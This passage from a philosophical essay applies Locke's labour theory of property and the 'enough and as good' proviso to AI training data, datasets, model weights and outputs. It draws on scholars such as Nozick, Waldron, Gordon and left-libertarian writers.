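The disadvantage is that the right belongs to whoever owns the site. The illustrator has it on a personal website, but on Instagram it belongs to Meta, which owns the platform. McIntyre replies that creators sometimes have enough leverage to negotiate protection. Bozenhard thinks that is true only of a few famous artists, and that the rest depend on galleries and large platforms to find an audience. The platform may also be the one doing the training. Meta trains on public posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram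 going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse, so artists there must accept the training or give up their audience on those platforms.

The gallery argument also doesn't depend on authors' labour, since a gallery could ban cameras even if its walls were empty. The gallery's rules bind only its visitors. If a fan reposts the Faustus drawing on a site that welcomes crawlers, the illustrator can object only as the person who made the drawing, not as the owner of a different site.

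Bozenhard looks to responsibility for the difference between human and machine learning. Creators are accountable for how they use other people's work, which Bozenhard calls "inspirational responsibility". Readers can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and blame a plagiarist. Even someone who only reads a book of misogynistic jokes may have to explain why. On the usual view, an AI model can't be blamed or give reasons for what it has learned. Bozenhard argues that inspirational responsibility sustains attribution, originality and trust among artists, and so could justify restricting machine learning without restricting human learning.

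Bozenhard considers the reply that a model's developers are responsible for what they train on, and answers that so many people might then share the responsibility that there would be too much of it. That answer seems weak, because a company that decides to crawl a site is easier to hold to account than most plagiarists. Nor does a machine's lack of responsibility imply that authors may forbid its use. A photocopier can't be responsible for anything either, and the usual conclusion is that the person using it is responsible. Bozenhard admits that the question of what property right the idea could support still has to be worked out.

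### The freedom to learn

Many defenders of AI training think it is a mistake to look for such a right, because nobody has ever needed permission to learn. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026) argues that people who can lawfully access a text are free to read, analyse and build on it, and that using a machine should not change that. Search engines copied much of the web on this basis, without negotiating with every site, and sent readers to publishers in return. Perault accepts that developers may not get around paywalls and that nobody may use a model to produce work that infringes copyright.

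But Perault, unlike McIntyre, would not let site owners use their terms of service to forbid training on public pages, or let platforms opt their users out by default. Perault cites an American court that refused to let the social network X enforce its terms against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data. The court worried that X would be deciding who may use data it did not own. In the early twentieth century the US Supreme Court similarly ruled against a publisher who had printed a notice in a book forbidding anyone to sell it for less than a dollar. These cases count against treating a website like a gallery, at least under American law, but they are less of a problem for authors, because the illustrator did make the drawing.

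Castro, in *Critics of Generative AI Are Worrying About the Wrong IP Issues*, argues along the same lines for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Castro points out that museums don't charge aspiring painters more for a ticket, and art students don't pay a fee to the people whose technique they study. Castro adds that no single artist contributes much. In a sample of 12 million of the 600 million pictures behind Stable Diffusion, the most frequent artist was Thomas Kinkade, with 9,268 pictures. Castro puts his share at 0.0015% of the dataset, but that figure divides the count from the sample by the size of the full dataset. Within the sample his share is about 0.08%, some fifty times larger. Both shares are small, but that doesn't answer Goetze, since someone who takes one ear of wheat from each of a million farms still hasn't paid for any of it.

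Several people who make this case would profit if it prevailed. Perault's essay, which argues that strict rules would hurt start-ups most, appeared on the site of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. OpenAI (2025) asked the White House for a copyright strategy "that promotes the freedom to learn", and warned that the United States could otherwise lose its lead in AI to China. TheWrap's *OpenAI Argues US Will Forfeit AI Lead to China* notes that *The New York Times*, which also has money at stake, was suing the company over the use of its articles. Other defenders of the view have less obvious interests. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) holds that nobody should need "a permission slip to read a webpage", by eye or with software, and warns that licensing would make research too complicated and expensive.

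Atkinson (2025) argues in *Unfair Learning* that the comparison with human learners counts against developers. If a company may copy any work that would improve its model, then a student should be able to download every novel, film and song that would improve the student, which the law does not allow. People are free to learn from a book they have obtained lawfully, but this freedom has never included a right to the copy. Atkinson also points out that people post pirated books on the public web. A further argument in the paper is that the law developed around people with imperfect memories, who can read a couple of books a day at best, whereas software can process many thousands a day and a model can then recite some passages exactly.

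Perault could reply that a browser also copies a page to display it, and readers need no licence for that. So Atkinson's comparison is most damaging to a developer who downloads pirated novels, and less damaging to one who crawls public blogs. With blogs, the remaining differences between machines and readers are speed and scale. Those may be good reasons for lawmakers to treat the two differently, but they don't show that a blogger's labour gives the blogger title to what anyone learns from the blog.

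### What the illustrator can claim

The labour argument gives the illustrator a reasonable claim over copies, because a developer who saves the drawing has the whole product of the illustrator's work. By posting it, the illustrator accepted the copies that browsers need to make, but not every later use of the file. The claim is weaker than a farmer's claim to grain, because Locke's argument from food doesn't cover things that many people can use at once. Extending Locke's theory to copies therefore means relying on the labourer's title alone.

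Authors' labour gives them no such claim over what a model learns. Apart from the works it memorises, a model learns things like how horns curve, how shadows fall and which shapes people call a devil. These are the creative building-blocks in Goetze's third step, and his argument works only if they are free to use, because otherwise the illustrator could not have come to own the drawing. If the illustrator could stop others from learning these things, earlier artists could have stopped the illustrator. A distinctive style such as Rutkowski's is the hardest case, since one person's labour did create it. But other painters may imitate it by hand, and unless that is also theft, labour doesn't make the style his property.

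So authors can have a say over training only through their say over copying. That still gives them some bargaining power, because a developer has to copy a work to train on it, and an author who can refuse the copy can also ask for payment. But the labour argument for this say depends on how long the developer keeps the copy. If a program fetched each page, adjusted the weights and deleted the page at once, its copy would last no longer than a browser's. The illustrator could still object that browsers had permission and this program did not, but the labour argument would add little to that objection.

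Some writers want new law to give authors a direct say over training. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a right for copyright holders over AI training on their work. RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* explains that the right would cover machine learning but not human learning. Once an author registered a work, developers would need permission to train on it. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era* proposes making this a seventh exclusive right in American copyright law, because markets for human writing and art may not survive if AI can instantly paraphrase whatever people make.

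That may be a good reason, but it concerns what will happen to writers and artists and doesn't depend on Locke's argument about labour. The works' value to developers doesn't show that authors' labour gives them a say over training either. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) calls the inference from value to a right the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy. A farmer can't charge passers-by for the shade of a tree, for example, even if they value it on a hot day.

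If authors cannot own the patterns in their work because the patterns are common to everyone, a developer also cannot claim them on the grounds that it was the first to extract them from two billion pages.

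## What a developer's labour can make its own

Even without any claim to the patterns themselves, a developer can claim what it built with them, such as its dataset and its model. Locke seems at first to support this claim. He thinks a hunter may call a hare his own while he is still chasing it (§30), and training a model takes much more work than chasing a hare.

### Engineers, labellers and horses

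People work at every stage of building a model. Engineers write the crawler and the filters that clean the pages it collects, hired workers label examples (for instance, by marking the better of two answers), and researchers run experiments to choose the method and the mixture of data. Machines do most of the rest, and a training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. After the first run, developers retrain the model from time to time on newly collected data, as *Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (2024) describes, and may adjust (fine-tune) it for a particular field.

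Locke would count nearly all the human work as labour, because he requires very little. Picking up an acorn or filling a jug qualifies, although neither takes skill or improves the thing. The research qualifies too, if Mossoff's *Saving Locke from Marx* (2012) is right that by labour Locke meant production, which is intellectual as well as physical.

The developer is a company, and its employees did the work. Locke deals with hired work in a single phrase, "the Turfs my Servant has cut" (§28), and he treats the servant's labour, like the horse's grazing, as the master's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Macpherson took this to show that people can sell their labour. If so, a developer owns whatever its engineers and labellers would otherwise have owned.

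Kotef, in *Locke's Consuming Individual*, finds that step harder to explain. A horse cannot own anything, but a servant is an independent person who has sold some of his time. Locke has just said that each person's labour is unquestionably their own, yet he never explains why the turf isn't the servant's. Kotef argues that Locke's owner is really a household. Servants legally belonged to the household, so their work counted as the work of its head.

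A salaried engineer fits that picture poorly, and someone who labels images at home for a subcontractor doesn't fit it at all. The developer would do better to rely on the employment contract. Most people think a carpenter who sells a day's work has no claim on the table, at least if the carpenter had a real choice about selling it. A. John Simmons, another interpreter of Locke, thinks Locke underestimated how far wage labour would make the poor dependent on the rich. That worry probably applies more to labellers than to engineers.

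The horse is a better comparison for the machines. Mazzi, in *Post-Human Creativity and the Evaluation of Intellectual Property Justifications*, objects that algorithms do not labour in any meaningful sense, because they exert no will, feel no effort and pursue no goals. That is a good reason to deny that a crawler owns anything, but in Locke's example the grass belongs to the horse's owner, not the horse. Russell's *Locke on Land and Labor* (2004) suggests a way to tell when a machine's work counts as its owner's, arguing that labour, for Locke, gives direction to materials that have none of their own. On that view, a crawler that works through its owner's list of sites extends the owner's labour much as a plough does, however little time anyone spent on the list. A forgotten program that went on saving pages for years would be a doubtful case.

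All this assumes that the developer was entitled to use the pages, as the servant's master was entitled to the turf.

### Tomato juice in the sea

Suppose that all the labour counts as the developer's. On Locke's account, mixing that labour with a thing makes the thing the developer's too. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why someone who mixes what they own with what they don't own should gain the thing instead of losing what they mixed in. He imagined pouring a can of his own tomato juice into the sea so that it spread evenly, and asked whether he would then own the sea or would have "foolishly dissipated" his juice.

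Some of Locke's defenders reject Nozick's comparison between mixing labour with a thing and pouring tomato juice into the sea. The essay *John Locke*, from a libertarian website, dismisses the example as sophistry. It argues that Locke wasn't talking about mingling molecules, and that labour matters to him because it is the only means by which people can exercise their right to preserve themselves. It adds that Locke thought labour so much a part of a person that nobody can give it up. This is a good defence of a man gathering acorns to eat, but a company's ownership of a model doesn't meet a need like that. And if nobody can give up their labour, the turf a servant cuts belongs to the servant, and a model belongs to the engineers who built it. A developer therefore can't combine this reply with Locke's claim that the turf his servant cuts is his own.

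In an essay for Liberty Fund (2021), Bas van der Vossen concedes more to Nozick. He grants that metaphors aren't arguments and that §27 does little to explain why people own the fruits of their labour. He argues instead from freedom, on the grounds that nobody may force a person to serve other people's goals, and that this has to include the person's work. Simmons similarly treats labour as purposeful activity and thinks that private property helps people to direct their own lives. On these views, an engineer who trained a small model at home would have a decent claim to it. A corporation has no life to direct, so its claim would have to come from the people who work for it or invest in it.

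James Tully reads Locke as holding that makers own what they make, as God owns human beings because he made them. On this reading, ownership doesn't depend on mixing labour with a thing. Jeremy Waldron objected that human makers would then have rights as absolute as God's. Gopal Sreenivasan answered that only creating, which only God can do, gives an absolute right, and that human making gives a weaker one. Simmons rejects Tully's reading because Locke thinks people own themselves, and nobody made themselves. Still, Tully's reading suits a developer better than the other replies do, since people make models. But it gives the developer no claim to the pages, which the developer only collected.

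Nozick's example closely fits those pages, because a developer spreads its labour very thinly. If a thousand people each worked 2,000 hours preparing Common Crawl's 2.14 billion pages, they would spend a little over three seconds on a page that its author may have spent a week writing.

Mancilla, in *A Can of Tomato Juice in the Sea*, uses the example against companies that patent a plant after changing perhaps one gene in 32,000. The companies can say that they worked hard, but Mancilla answers that hard work on a thing doesn't always make it yours. In 1969 the artists Christo and Jeanne-Claude wrapped two and a half kilometres of the Sydney coast in fabric, with a team that put in 17,000 hours, and they never claimed to own it. Mancilla doesn't think usefulness establishes ownership either. An artist who dyed the whole sea red for a few seconds might delight thousands of people, but those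 people still wouldn't accept that the artist owned the sea.

In the developer's case, the web takes the place of the sea. Spending three seconds filtering a page doesn't give anyone title to it, and billions of such seconds don't add up to title to all the pages. But Mancilla's artist also plans to record the event, and the recording would surely belong to the artist. A model is more like the recording, because it is a new object that the developer made while working on the pages, which are all still there. Nozick's objection therefore defeats a claim to the pages but doesn't settle who owns the weights.

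### Nine-tenths of the value

A developer might prefer Locke's other argument, that labour "puts the difference of value on every thing" (§40). He first credits labour with nine-tenths of the useful products of the earth and then, for most of them, with ninety-nine hundredths. He compares bread with acorns and wine with water (§42). He values a year's benefit from an English acre of wheat at five pounds, and claims that the inhabitants of America get less than a thousandth of that from an equally fertile acre (§43). A developer could similarly argue that its engineers' labour accounts for most of the value of a model made from raw web pages.

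Locke probably did not mean this as a ground for ownership. Olivecrona (1974), in *Locke's theory of appropriation*, holds that these paragraphs defend the distribution of property in Locke's day by arguing that almost none of its value came from what had once been common. He thinks Locke probably added them later. G. A. Cohen also separates the two arguments, as Lucero-Montaño explains in *G. A. Cohen*. In §27 a labourer owns a thing because their labour is in it, whether or not the labour improved it. The argument from value bases ownership on the improvement, however little labour it took. In AI development, a failed training run may contain as much labour as a successful one and add no value.

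Cohen mainly criticises how Locke reaches his fractions. Locke takes what land yields with labour, subtracts what it yields without, and divides the difference by the yield with labour. Cohen supposes that one hour of digging turns a trickle of ten gallons a year into a well that gives a thousand. Under Locke's method, 99 per cent of the water is due to the digging and 1 per cent to the land, which is plainly wrong.

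The same thing happens with a model. A company might train a cooking assistant on a million recipe pages and find that it answers eighty of a hundred test questions. Without the engineering, a keyword search of the saved pages would answer eight. By subtraction, the engineering produced seventy-two of the eighty answers, or 90 per cent of the value, which is Locke's first fraction. With the engineering but no pages, the program would have nothing to learn from and would answer no questions, so by the same method the pages produced 100 per cent of the value, and the two shares add up to 190 per cent.

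Taking away only part of each input doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that an earlier version, with fewer pages and older software, answered twenty questions. New software alone would have raised the score to fifty and extra pages alone to thirty, but both together raised it to eighty. If the company counts the software first, the software added thirty answers and the pages thirty. If it counts the pages first, they added ten and the software fifty. Nothing about the model determines which to count first. Averaging the two results gives the software forty and the pages twenty. That might be a sensible way to divide a payment, but it depends on people agreeing to the rule, and Locke's argument requires a fact about who produced what.

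Russell thinks Cohen misses Locke's point. On Russell's reading, labour contributes something different in kind from land, the direction that turns soil and seed into bread. That may support the farmer's claim to the field, because nobody had given the field any direction before. But cooks had already given recipe pages direction by writing them for other people to cook from. By the standard Locke applies to a loaf of bread, much of the labour in the cooking assistant is the cooks'. Locke calls what nature supplies "the almost worthless materials" (§43), which describes few of the pages a developer wants to keep.

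### The dataset and the weights

Kotef hypothesises that Locke's talk of mixing came partly from Roman law, which had rules for mixed property. If someone made mead from one person's honey and another's wine, the mead was a new thing and belonged to its maker. If two people's corn ended up in one heap, it was still corn and stayed with its original owners. An arm welded to a statue became part of the statue, but the owner of an arm fixed on with lead could still reclaim it. The Roman rules are useful even if Locke never had them in mind.

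The pages in a curated dataset stay separate, like the grains in a heap of corn. Each page reads much as it did before, and anyone could pick out an illustrator's drawing and delete it. So the developer's labour gives it no title to the pages. The developer does own what it added, such as the labels and sample answers its staff wrote, and arguably the selection itself, which may have taken months of experiments. A rival who copied the finished selection would be taking the benefit of that work, but one who crawled the same sites and filtered the pages afresh would not.

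The weights are more like mead. Nobody can separate out each author's contribution, and a table of numbers that predicts text is a different kind of thing from the text. The weights therefore belong to the developer under both the Roman rule and Tully's. Memorised passages are an exception. Nobody can easily separate them from the weights, but the model can reproduce them word for word, so they are still the original text.

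*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) would in effect extend that exception to the whole model. It treats training as data compression and the weights as a copy or derivative of the protected works. It also suggests that the developer could protect its investment through the *sui generis* right, a separate right that EU law gives to those who invest substantially in making a database. Authors and developers would then both have claims on the same weights. The compression view works well for memorised passages but less well for everything else.

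The developer's claim also faces the objection that people did little of the work. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that ownership claims over weights are weak because training is semi-automated and partly random. People make only high-level choices, such as the data and the method, which the paper compares to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. That may be right about copyright, which requires human creativity. Locke requires much less. He holds that the grass a man's horse eats on the common becomes the man's property, though the man makes no creative choices about it.

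Even so, the developer's title covers only one particular set of weights, so anyone may train another model on the same pages. A company that says copying a drawing takes nothing from the illustrator also can't easily call it theft when someone copies its weights.

### Answers and personal assistants

Labour gives a weaker claim to what the model produces. Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, argues that labour cannot justify owning the raw output of a generative model. Like a client who commissions a painting, a user who writes a prompt supplies an idea and some limits, but a statistical process that the user cannot predict turns the idea into particular words or brushstrokes. So the user's labour gives them title only to the prompt and to any separate changes they make afterwards. The developer's engineers didn't choose the words or brushstrokes either, so the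 argument seems to rule out their claim as well.

Elmahjub reports that authorities have disagreed about how much work is enough for copyright in an AI-generated image. The US Copyright Office refused to register Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* although he had gone through more than 600 rounds of prompting. In 2023 a Beijing court protected an image because its maker had selected and adjusted prompts at length. In 2025 another Chinese court ruled against a designer who had used the image generator Midjourney to draw a butterfly-shaped children's chair and admitted that she couldn't reproduce the pictures.

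Elmahjub also argues that giving users the whole output would break the proportion between labour and property in Locke's theory. §28 doesn't support this very well, because the man under the oak gets a whole acorn just for picking it up. But nobody else had worked on the acorn, whereas a model's answer about why Faustus never repents depends on the work of engineers and of people who wrote about the play. Locke never explains how several labourers should share one thing.

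Labour does not settle who owns a model's answer when the user only hires the model. The user could argue that the model does the user's work, as Locke's horse does its owner's work when it bites the grass, and that the answer therefore belongs to the user. But the developer owns the model, so ownership of the answer depends on the terms of hire.

Kreuder (2023), in *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?*, proposes that programmers and the people whose work went into the dataset each have at least a partial claim to the output, because the model could not produce it without both. Kreuder denies that teachers would likewise own part of their students' essays, because a model's output depends wholly on its input and lacks human spontaneity. But being indispensable isn't enough for a share. A model can't run without electricity, and few people would say the power company owns part of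 the answers. The developer did pay the power company and didn't pay the authors, but that supports the authors' complaint about the copying better than a claim to a share in every answer. Mazzi adds that it is unclear how anyone would measure what programmers, data curators and users each contributed, though the cooking assistant shows that better measurement might not help.

Frazier's *Locke, Meet Claude* (2026) makes a larger claim for users. People increasingly adapt AI tools to their own values and goals, and agents may soon read their emails and files with their consent. Frazier argues that this labour makes personalised AI a form of property, and that the more personal a tool becomes, the harder it should be for governments to interfere with it. Frazier calls the argument deliberately incomplete and directs it mainly at the state. But property in Locke's sense excludes everyone else,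 including the company that runs the model.

A user usually adds very little to a model compared with everything else that went into it. A few pages of preferences and corrections belong to the user, who can reasonably ask to take them to another service, but they don't justify a claim to the model itself, especially as the same weights serve many other people at once. Someone who downloads V4 and spends months fine-tuning it at home has a better claim, at least to the changes. If a user's emails could earn a share of the model, the people who wrote the training pages would have earned a far larger one. Frazier, who accuses big studios of abusing copyright to block training, would probably not accept that conclusion.

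| Thing claimed | What labour-mixing supports | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | Ownership of the crawler and filters | The pages stay as they were, and many have owners |
| Curated dataset | Ownership of added labels and sample answers, and arguably of the selection | The pages inside it |
| Weights | Ownership of one particular set of numbers | Memorised passages, general patterns and models that others train |
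| Raw outputs | Ownership of the prompt and of separate edits | The words or picture that the model generated |
| Personalised model | The user's ownership of their files, preferences and adjustments | The underlying weights |

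## Five readings of "enough and as good"

A developer may have a good claim to its weights and still owe something to the people it shuts out. Philosophers disagree about whether Locke's clause, which begins "at least where", sets a condition and, if so, how much is enough. Those who proposed the main readings were not writing about training data.

An invented island makes the differences easier to see. It has 110 acres of wild ground, each bearing one basket of fruit a year. Ten people land, and each fences eleven acres. A cultivated acre yields ten baskets, a ratio Locke thought very low, so each person grows 110 baskets a year. Then an eleventh person, Ruth, arrives and finds no land left. If nobody had fenced anything, the eleven of them would have shared the wild fruit and had ten baskets each. A person can survive on six. The most that any of the ten offers Ruth for farm work is twelve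 baskets a year.

### Only waste and charity

Jeremy Waldron would say that the ten did nothing wrong by leaving Ruth no land. On his reading, leaving enough and as good is sufficient for a just title but not necessary, so someone who leaves nothing may still own what they took. Ruth has two other protections, the waste limit and a duty of charity from Locke's *First Treatise*, which gives a person in extreme want a right to enough of another's surplus to survive.

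Waldron's arguments have won few converts, but Layman (2015), in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, finds them compelling. The wording supports Waldron. Someone who says that a shop is open, at least on weekdays, hasn't said that it closes on Saturdays. The order of the chapter also supports his reading. Four paragraphs after the clause, Locke imagines a critic objecting that anybody could now take as much as they like, and he answers with the waste limit alone. That would be odd if he had just given a different answer. A strict condition would also clash with Locke's view that people's first duty is to preserve themselves, because in a famine it could require a hungry person to leave the last apples for others.

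So Ruth may take any fruit that the ten are letting rot. If nobody would hire her, she could claim six baskets. Since she can earn twelve, she has no claim on the land.

Locke does seem troubled by scarcity, which is a difficulty for Waldron. Locke writes that in the early ages of plenty there was "no room for quarrel" about property, which suggests that there was room later. Layman agrees that something has gone wrong on an island like Ruth's, but denies that anyone has violated her rights. According to Layman, Locke thinks natural law aims at people's preservation, which includes their freedom from other people's arbitrary power as well as their food and shelter. Ruth eats better than she would have in the wild, but the ten set the terms she lives on as they please, which is objectionable even if those terms are kind.

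Layman also denies that people accepted such dependence when they accepted money. On this interpretation, Locke uses consent to explain how metal came to have value, not to justify the dependence that followed, because he thinks nobody can consent to another's arbitrary power. One farmer acting alone cannot end this dependence. If one of the ten divided their farm among its workers, the others would still dictate terms to everyone else, and new estates would soon grow. Layman concludes that people in this position have a duty to set up a government that can redistribute property.

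Waldron would demand little of a developer, since files don't spoil. But pages do vanish from the web, and a developer that deleted the last surviving copies to save on storage would be doing something close to what Locke's hunter did when he let his venison rot. Layman would also ask whether people now depend on the company's goodwill for things they need, and would look to legislators for a remedy instead of disputing the company's title. Layman's point about the generous farmer applies less well here, because a farm can feed only so many people, while anyone with suitable machines can run a model once its developer releases the weights. One company's generosity could therefore end a good deal of dependence.

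### The last acre

Most scholars read the clause as a necessary condition, so that someone who leaves too little gets no title. Their best argument, apart from Locke's remarks about quarrels, comes from the clause's role in his theory. Robert Filmer, the defender of absolute monarchy whom Locke was answering, had ridiculed Pufendorf's appeal to universal agreement, so Locke needed something else. Gordon (1993), in *A Property Right in Self-Expression*, argues that the proviso is Locke's replacement for consent. Someone who leaves enough and as good takes nothing from anyone, so nobody needs to agree.

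If taking something needs no consent because enough is left for others, that reason no longer applies when too little is left. Waldron's defenders can still appeal to Locke's point that people would starve while waiting for permission, but that justifies taking a meal better than it justifies fencing eleven acres.

The island breaks this condition, since the ten left Ruth no land. But the condition seems to forbid far more, as *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick 1974) showed with an argument that "zips back" from the last person to the first. Suppose the ten fenced their plots in turn. The tenth took the last of the land and left Ruth none, so the tenth fence was wrong. But then the ninth person had left the tenth no land that he could rightly take, so the ninth fence was wrong too, and so was the eighth. The argument ends with the first person, who fenced eleven acres while ninety-nine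 lay empty. If that was wrong, nobody can ever have acquired permanent property in land by Locke's method.

The proviso is even harder to satisfy if it also protects future generations. Layman cites John Sanders's point that if people must leave enough for everyone yet to be born, they may take almost nothing. The ten could have taken ten acres each and left ten for Ruth, but a twelfth arrival would have put all their titles in doubt again.

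A. John Simmons keeps the necessary condition but changes what it requires once land is scarce. Varden (2010), in *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso's Appeal to Scientific Knowledge*, explains that for Simmons, newcomers must then have the opportunity to make a living that leaves them independent and able to govern their own lives, but they needn't have land. Ruth's twelve baskets would probably not be enough, because the ten could dismiss her whenever they liked. A long lease on a few acres at a fair rent might be.

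On the traditional reading, the question for developers is whether a later collector can gather as much, and as good, as the first developers did. If only the text matters, Nozick's argument doesn't apply, because the hundredth crawler leaves the same pages for the next one. It applies only if something runs out, such as site owners' patience. Suppose an owner tolerates a hundred crawlers and bars the rest. On the strict reading, the hundredth crawl was wrong, and by Nozick's argument so was each earlier one, back to the first, which may have been a single visit that didn't burden the owner. That is as hard to believe as that the first fence on an empty island was wrong. Critics who want to use the traditional reading against developers therefore need something like Simmons's version of it.

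### No worse off than in what world?

Nozick's own solution distinguishes two ways in which someone's taking can make another person worse off. Ruth has lost the chance to improve her position by taking land of her own, and she has also lost the chance to wander over the island and pick fruit without owning any of it. A strict proviso counts both losses, while the weaker one Nozick adopts counts only the second. The weaker proviso keeps the argument from ruling out every enclosure back to the first, because a person who can no longer fence land may still be able to use it.

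His condition applies separately to each person who is no longer free to use the thing. If W measures how well off that person is, the condition requires that W(after) ≥ W(baseline). Ruth can earn twelve baskets, which is W(after), and would have picked ten, which is W(baseline), so the ten landowners have satisfied the condition. If they offered her only eight, they would break it, even though the island would still grow ten times as much food as before. They could then keep their land by making up the missing two baskets.

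For Nozick, only some losses breach the proviso. A farmer who takes land and then competes with an established seller makes that seller poorer but doesn't breach it. Events long after the taking can matter, though. A man who owns one of several water holes in a desert may not charge what he likes if all the others dry up. But a medical researcher who makes a drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, even if people will die without it, because they can get the same chemicals and so he hasn't deprived them of anything.

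A developer would like to be compared to the researcher, but the comparison works only while the web is as easily available to others as the chemicals were. If the pages close after the developer has finished scraping, its position begins to resemble that of the man with the last water hole. The researcher's privilege might also be temporary, since Nozick suggests that patents should expire after roughly the time somebody else would have needed to make the same invention. By that standard, a developer might claim exclusive control over what its model can do only until others would have built one as good.

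All this depends on the baseline. Nozick asks whether appropriation leaves people no worse off than "they would be how?" and says that the question needs more investigation, but doesn't pursue it. Milburn's *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* sets out the two main answers. One compares Ruth's position with a world in which nobody owned anything, where she would have ten baskets. The other compares it with a world in which one particular holding had stayed open. If the tenth farm had never existed, she could have earned her twelve baskets on another farm and picked, say, three more on the open ground in her spare time. She would then have had fifteen, so the tenth farm makes her worse off, and by the same reasoning so does each of the other nine.

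Milburn thinks Nozick meant the comparison with a world without property. Nozick spends a long paragraph on the benefits of private property as a system, which would be irrelevant to a test of single holdings. His examples involve desert water and castaways, where people might be worse off than if nobody owned anything. The test of single holdings would also condemn almost all property. One critic, Joachim Wündisch, imagines a woman who thinks timber is too expensive and claims a forest of her own. The price falls and the existing loggers lose money. Under that test, she would seem to owe them compensation.

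A world without property is a very low baseline, and Nozick expected his proviso to matter only in catastrophes. Milburn argues that the proviso can still be very demanding because it protects each individual, and some individuals get nothing out of private property, so any loss puts them below the baseline. Milburn's main example is wild animals, if they have rights. When a company fells the wood they live in, it can't point to the medicines and wages that compensate humans for such losses, and it can't pay the animals either.

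Sometimes no single owner is to blame. Milburn considers the people of Kiribati, a country of low islands that rising seas may cover because of emissions from property all over the world. They have shared in the gains from private property, so resettlement and a little compensation might be enough to satisfy the proviso. It doesn't matter who pays, but if nobody does, every holding that contributed to the harm is unjust.

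On the web, the closest parallel to the animals would be a reader who used to consult a site for free, finds that its owner has closed it to keep crawlers out, and never uses an AI model. Telling this reader that people have gained on average would be no answer. If many developers' crawlers together caused the closure, any one developer could put matters right for the reader, but if none did, all the developers' titles would be in doubt. Milburn admits that such a low baseline is awkward because few people alive today would exist in a world without property. The web avoids this problem because most of its users were born before anyone trained a large model on it.

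Another problem with the low baseline is that the benefits of a whole system don't justify every taking within it, as Spafford (2023) argues in *When 'Enough and as Good' is Not Good Enough*. A surgeon may cut open a patient's chest to save the patient's life, but may not leave a toy car inside, because the car doesn't help to save the patient. Similarly, a developer who says that AI has made everyone better off may have justified building models, but to justify keeping the weights to itself, it has to show that its exclusive control helps to produce the benefit. It could argue that investors wouldn't pay for training otherwise, though DeepSeek's release of V4 suggests that this isn't always true.

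### When a work changes the world around it

Gordon, a law professor, is the one writer here who applies the proviso to texts and inventions at length. The argument starts from the duty not to harm others. Suppose a woman has picked a pile of apples in a forest full of them, and a stranger takes the pile when he could easily have picked his own. He is using her to save himself trouble, and that wrong is the basis of her property right. But the same duty forbids her to harm other people's claim to the common, and Gordon holds that a natural right can't permit harm. So creators' rights end where they would leave others less able to use the common, which for Gordon includes a shared culture as well as land.

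Gordon's test is whether the people an owner excludes from a work are less able to use the common than if the work had never existed. She argues that a new work can fail this test even though everyone still has what they had before, because people change in response to what others make. Suppose someone invents a healthy enzyme, it is added to the drinking water, and some people then can't digest ordinary food without it. If the inventor forbids anyone else to make it, those people will starve with plenty of food around them. Similarly, once a culture has adopted Arabic numerals, a mathematician who may use only Roman ones can contribute almost nothing, though the Roman numerals are all still there. In both cases, the people excluded have enough left, but it is no longer as good.

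For land, Gordon accepts that economic gains may make up for a loss, so Ruth's wages might compensate her. The result would be different if the ten had taken only ten acres each and left ten for Ruth, but one of them had invented a fertiliser that spread through the soil and left it unable to grow anything without further doses. Ruth would have as much land as anybody but could grow nothing on it without the fertiliser. On Gordon's view, the inventor couldn't forbid her to make the fertiliser but might still charge her for it. If it raised her crop from a hundred baskets to two hundred, a fee of up to a hundred baskets would leave her no worse off than if nobody had invented it. Gordon proposes fees of this kind when the user makes money from a work, but thinks that no payment can make up for losing the freedom to comment on one's own culture.

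Gordon counts only harm to people's use of the common. If a site loses visitors and income to a chatbot, that loss alone doesn't breach her proviso, just as lost sales don't breach Nozick's. But the fact that texts are non-rival helps developers less on her account than they might expect. If an author writes to earn a living, a copier who takes that living harms the author as much as a thief would, and the public's gain from cheap copies doesn't excuse the harm.

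As a latecomer to the culture, a developer can argue that it needs some freedom to use works that have become part of the language people think in. But it is also a creator, so those who come after it can make the same argument against it. For example, a programmer might inherit a million lines of code that a model wrote and that no one at the firm has ever understood. If the developer then cuts off the firm's access to the model, the programmer may be worse off than if the model had never existed. Gordon's reading would give that programmer some claim to go on using the model.

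The difficulty is that owners lose control in proportion to their success, because people rely most on the works that have changed the culture most. The firm also chose its tools, unlike people who had no choice about what was in their water. Gordon replies that people can't know in advance how a work will change them. That reply fits a child who grows up with an advertising jingle better than a company that signs a contract. Someone would also have to work out how each user would have fared without the work, and Gordon concedes that the ideal scheme of payments would need an administrator who could see everything.

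### Ten acres each

Nozick's proviso lets the ten keep 110 baskets each while Ruth earns twelve. Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, follows G. A. Cohen in objecting that the proviso rewards the "first grabber", who can take every opportunity for improvement and owe the others only the life they would have had as hunters and gatherers. It's hard to see why arriving earlier should entitle the ten to nearly all the gains from the land.

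Left-libertarians therefore require equal shares. *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* (Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka) defines their view by two principles. People fully own themselves, as other libertarians think, and natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Left-libertarians disagree about what makes shares equal. Hillel Steiner would let the ten keep the land if they paid each member of society an equal share of its competitive value, which is what people would bid for it unimproved. If people would bid four baskets a year for each acre, the island is worth 440 baskets a year and each of the eleven is entitled to 40. Each of the ten holds land worth 44 baskets a year, so each owes Ruth four, and she receives 40 without working for anyone. *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* (Steiner 2009) concludes that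 everyone has a right to an unconditional grant of capital at the start.

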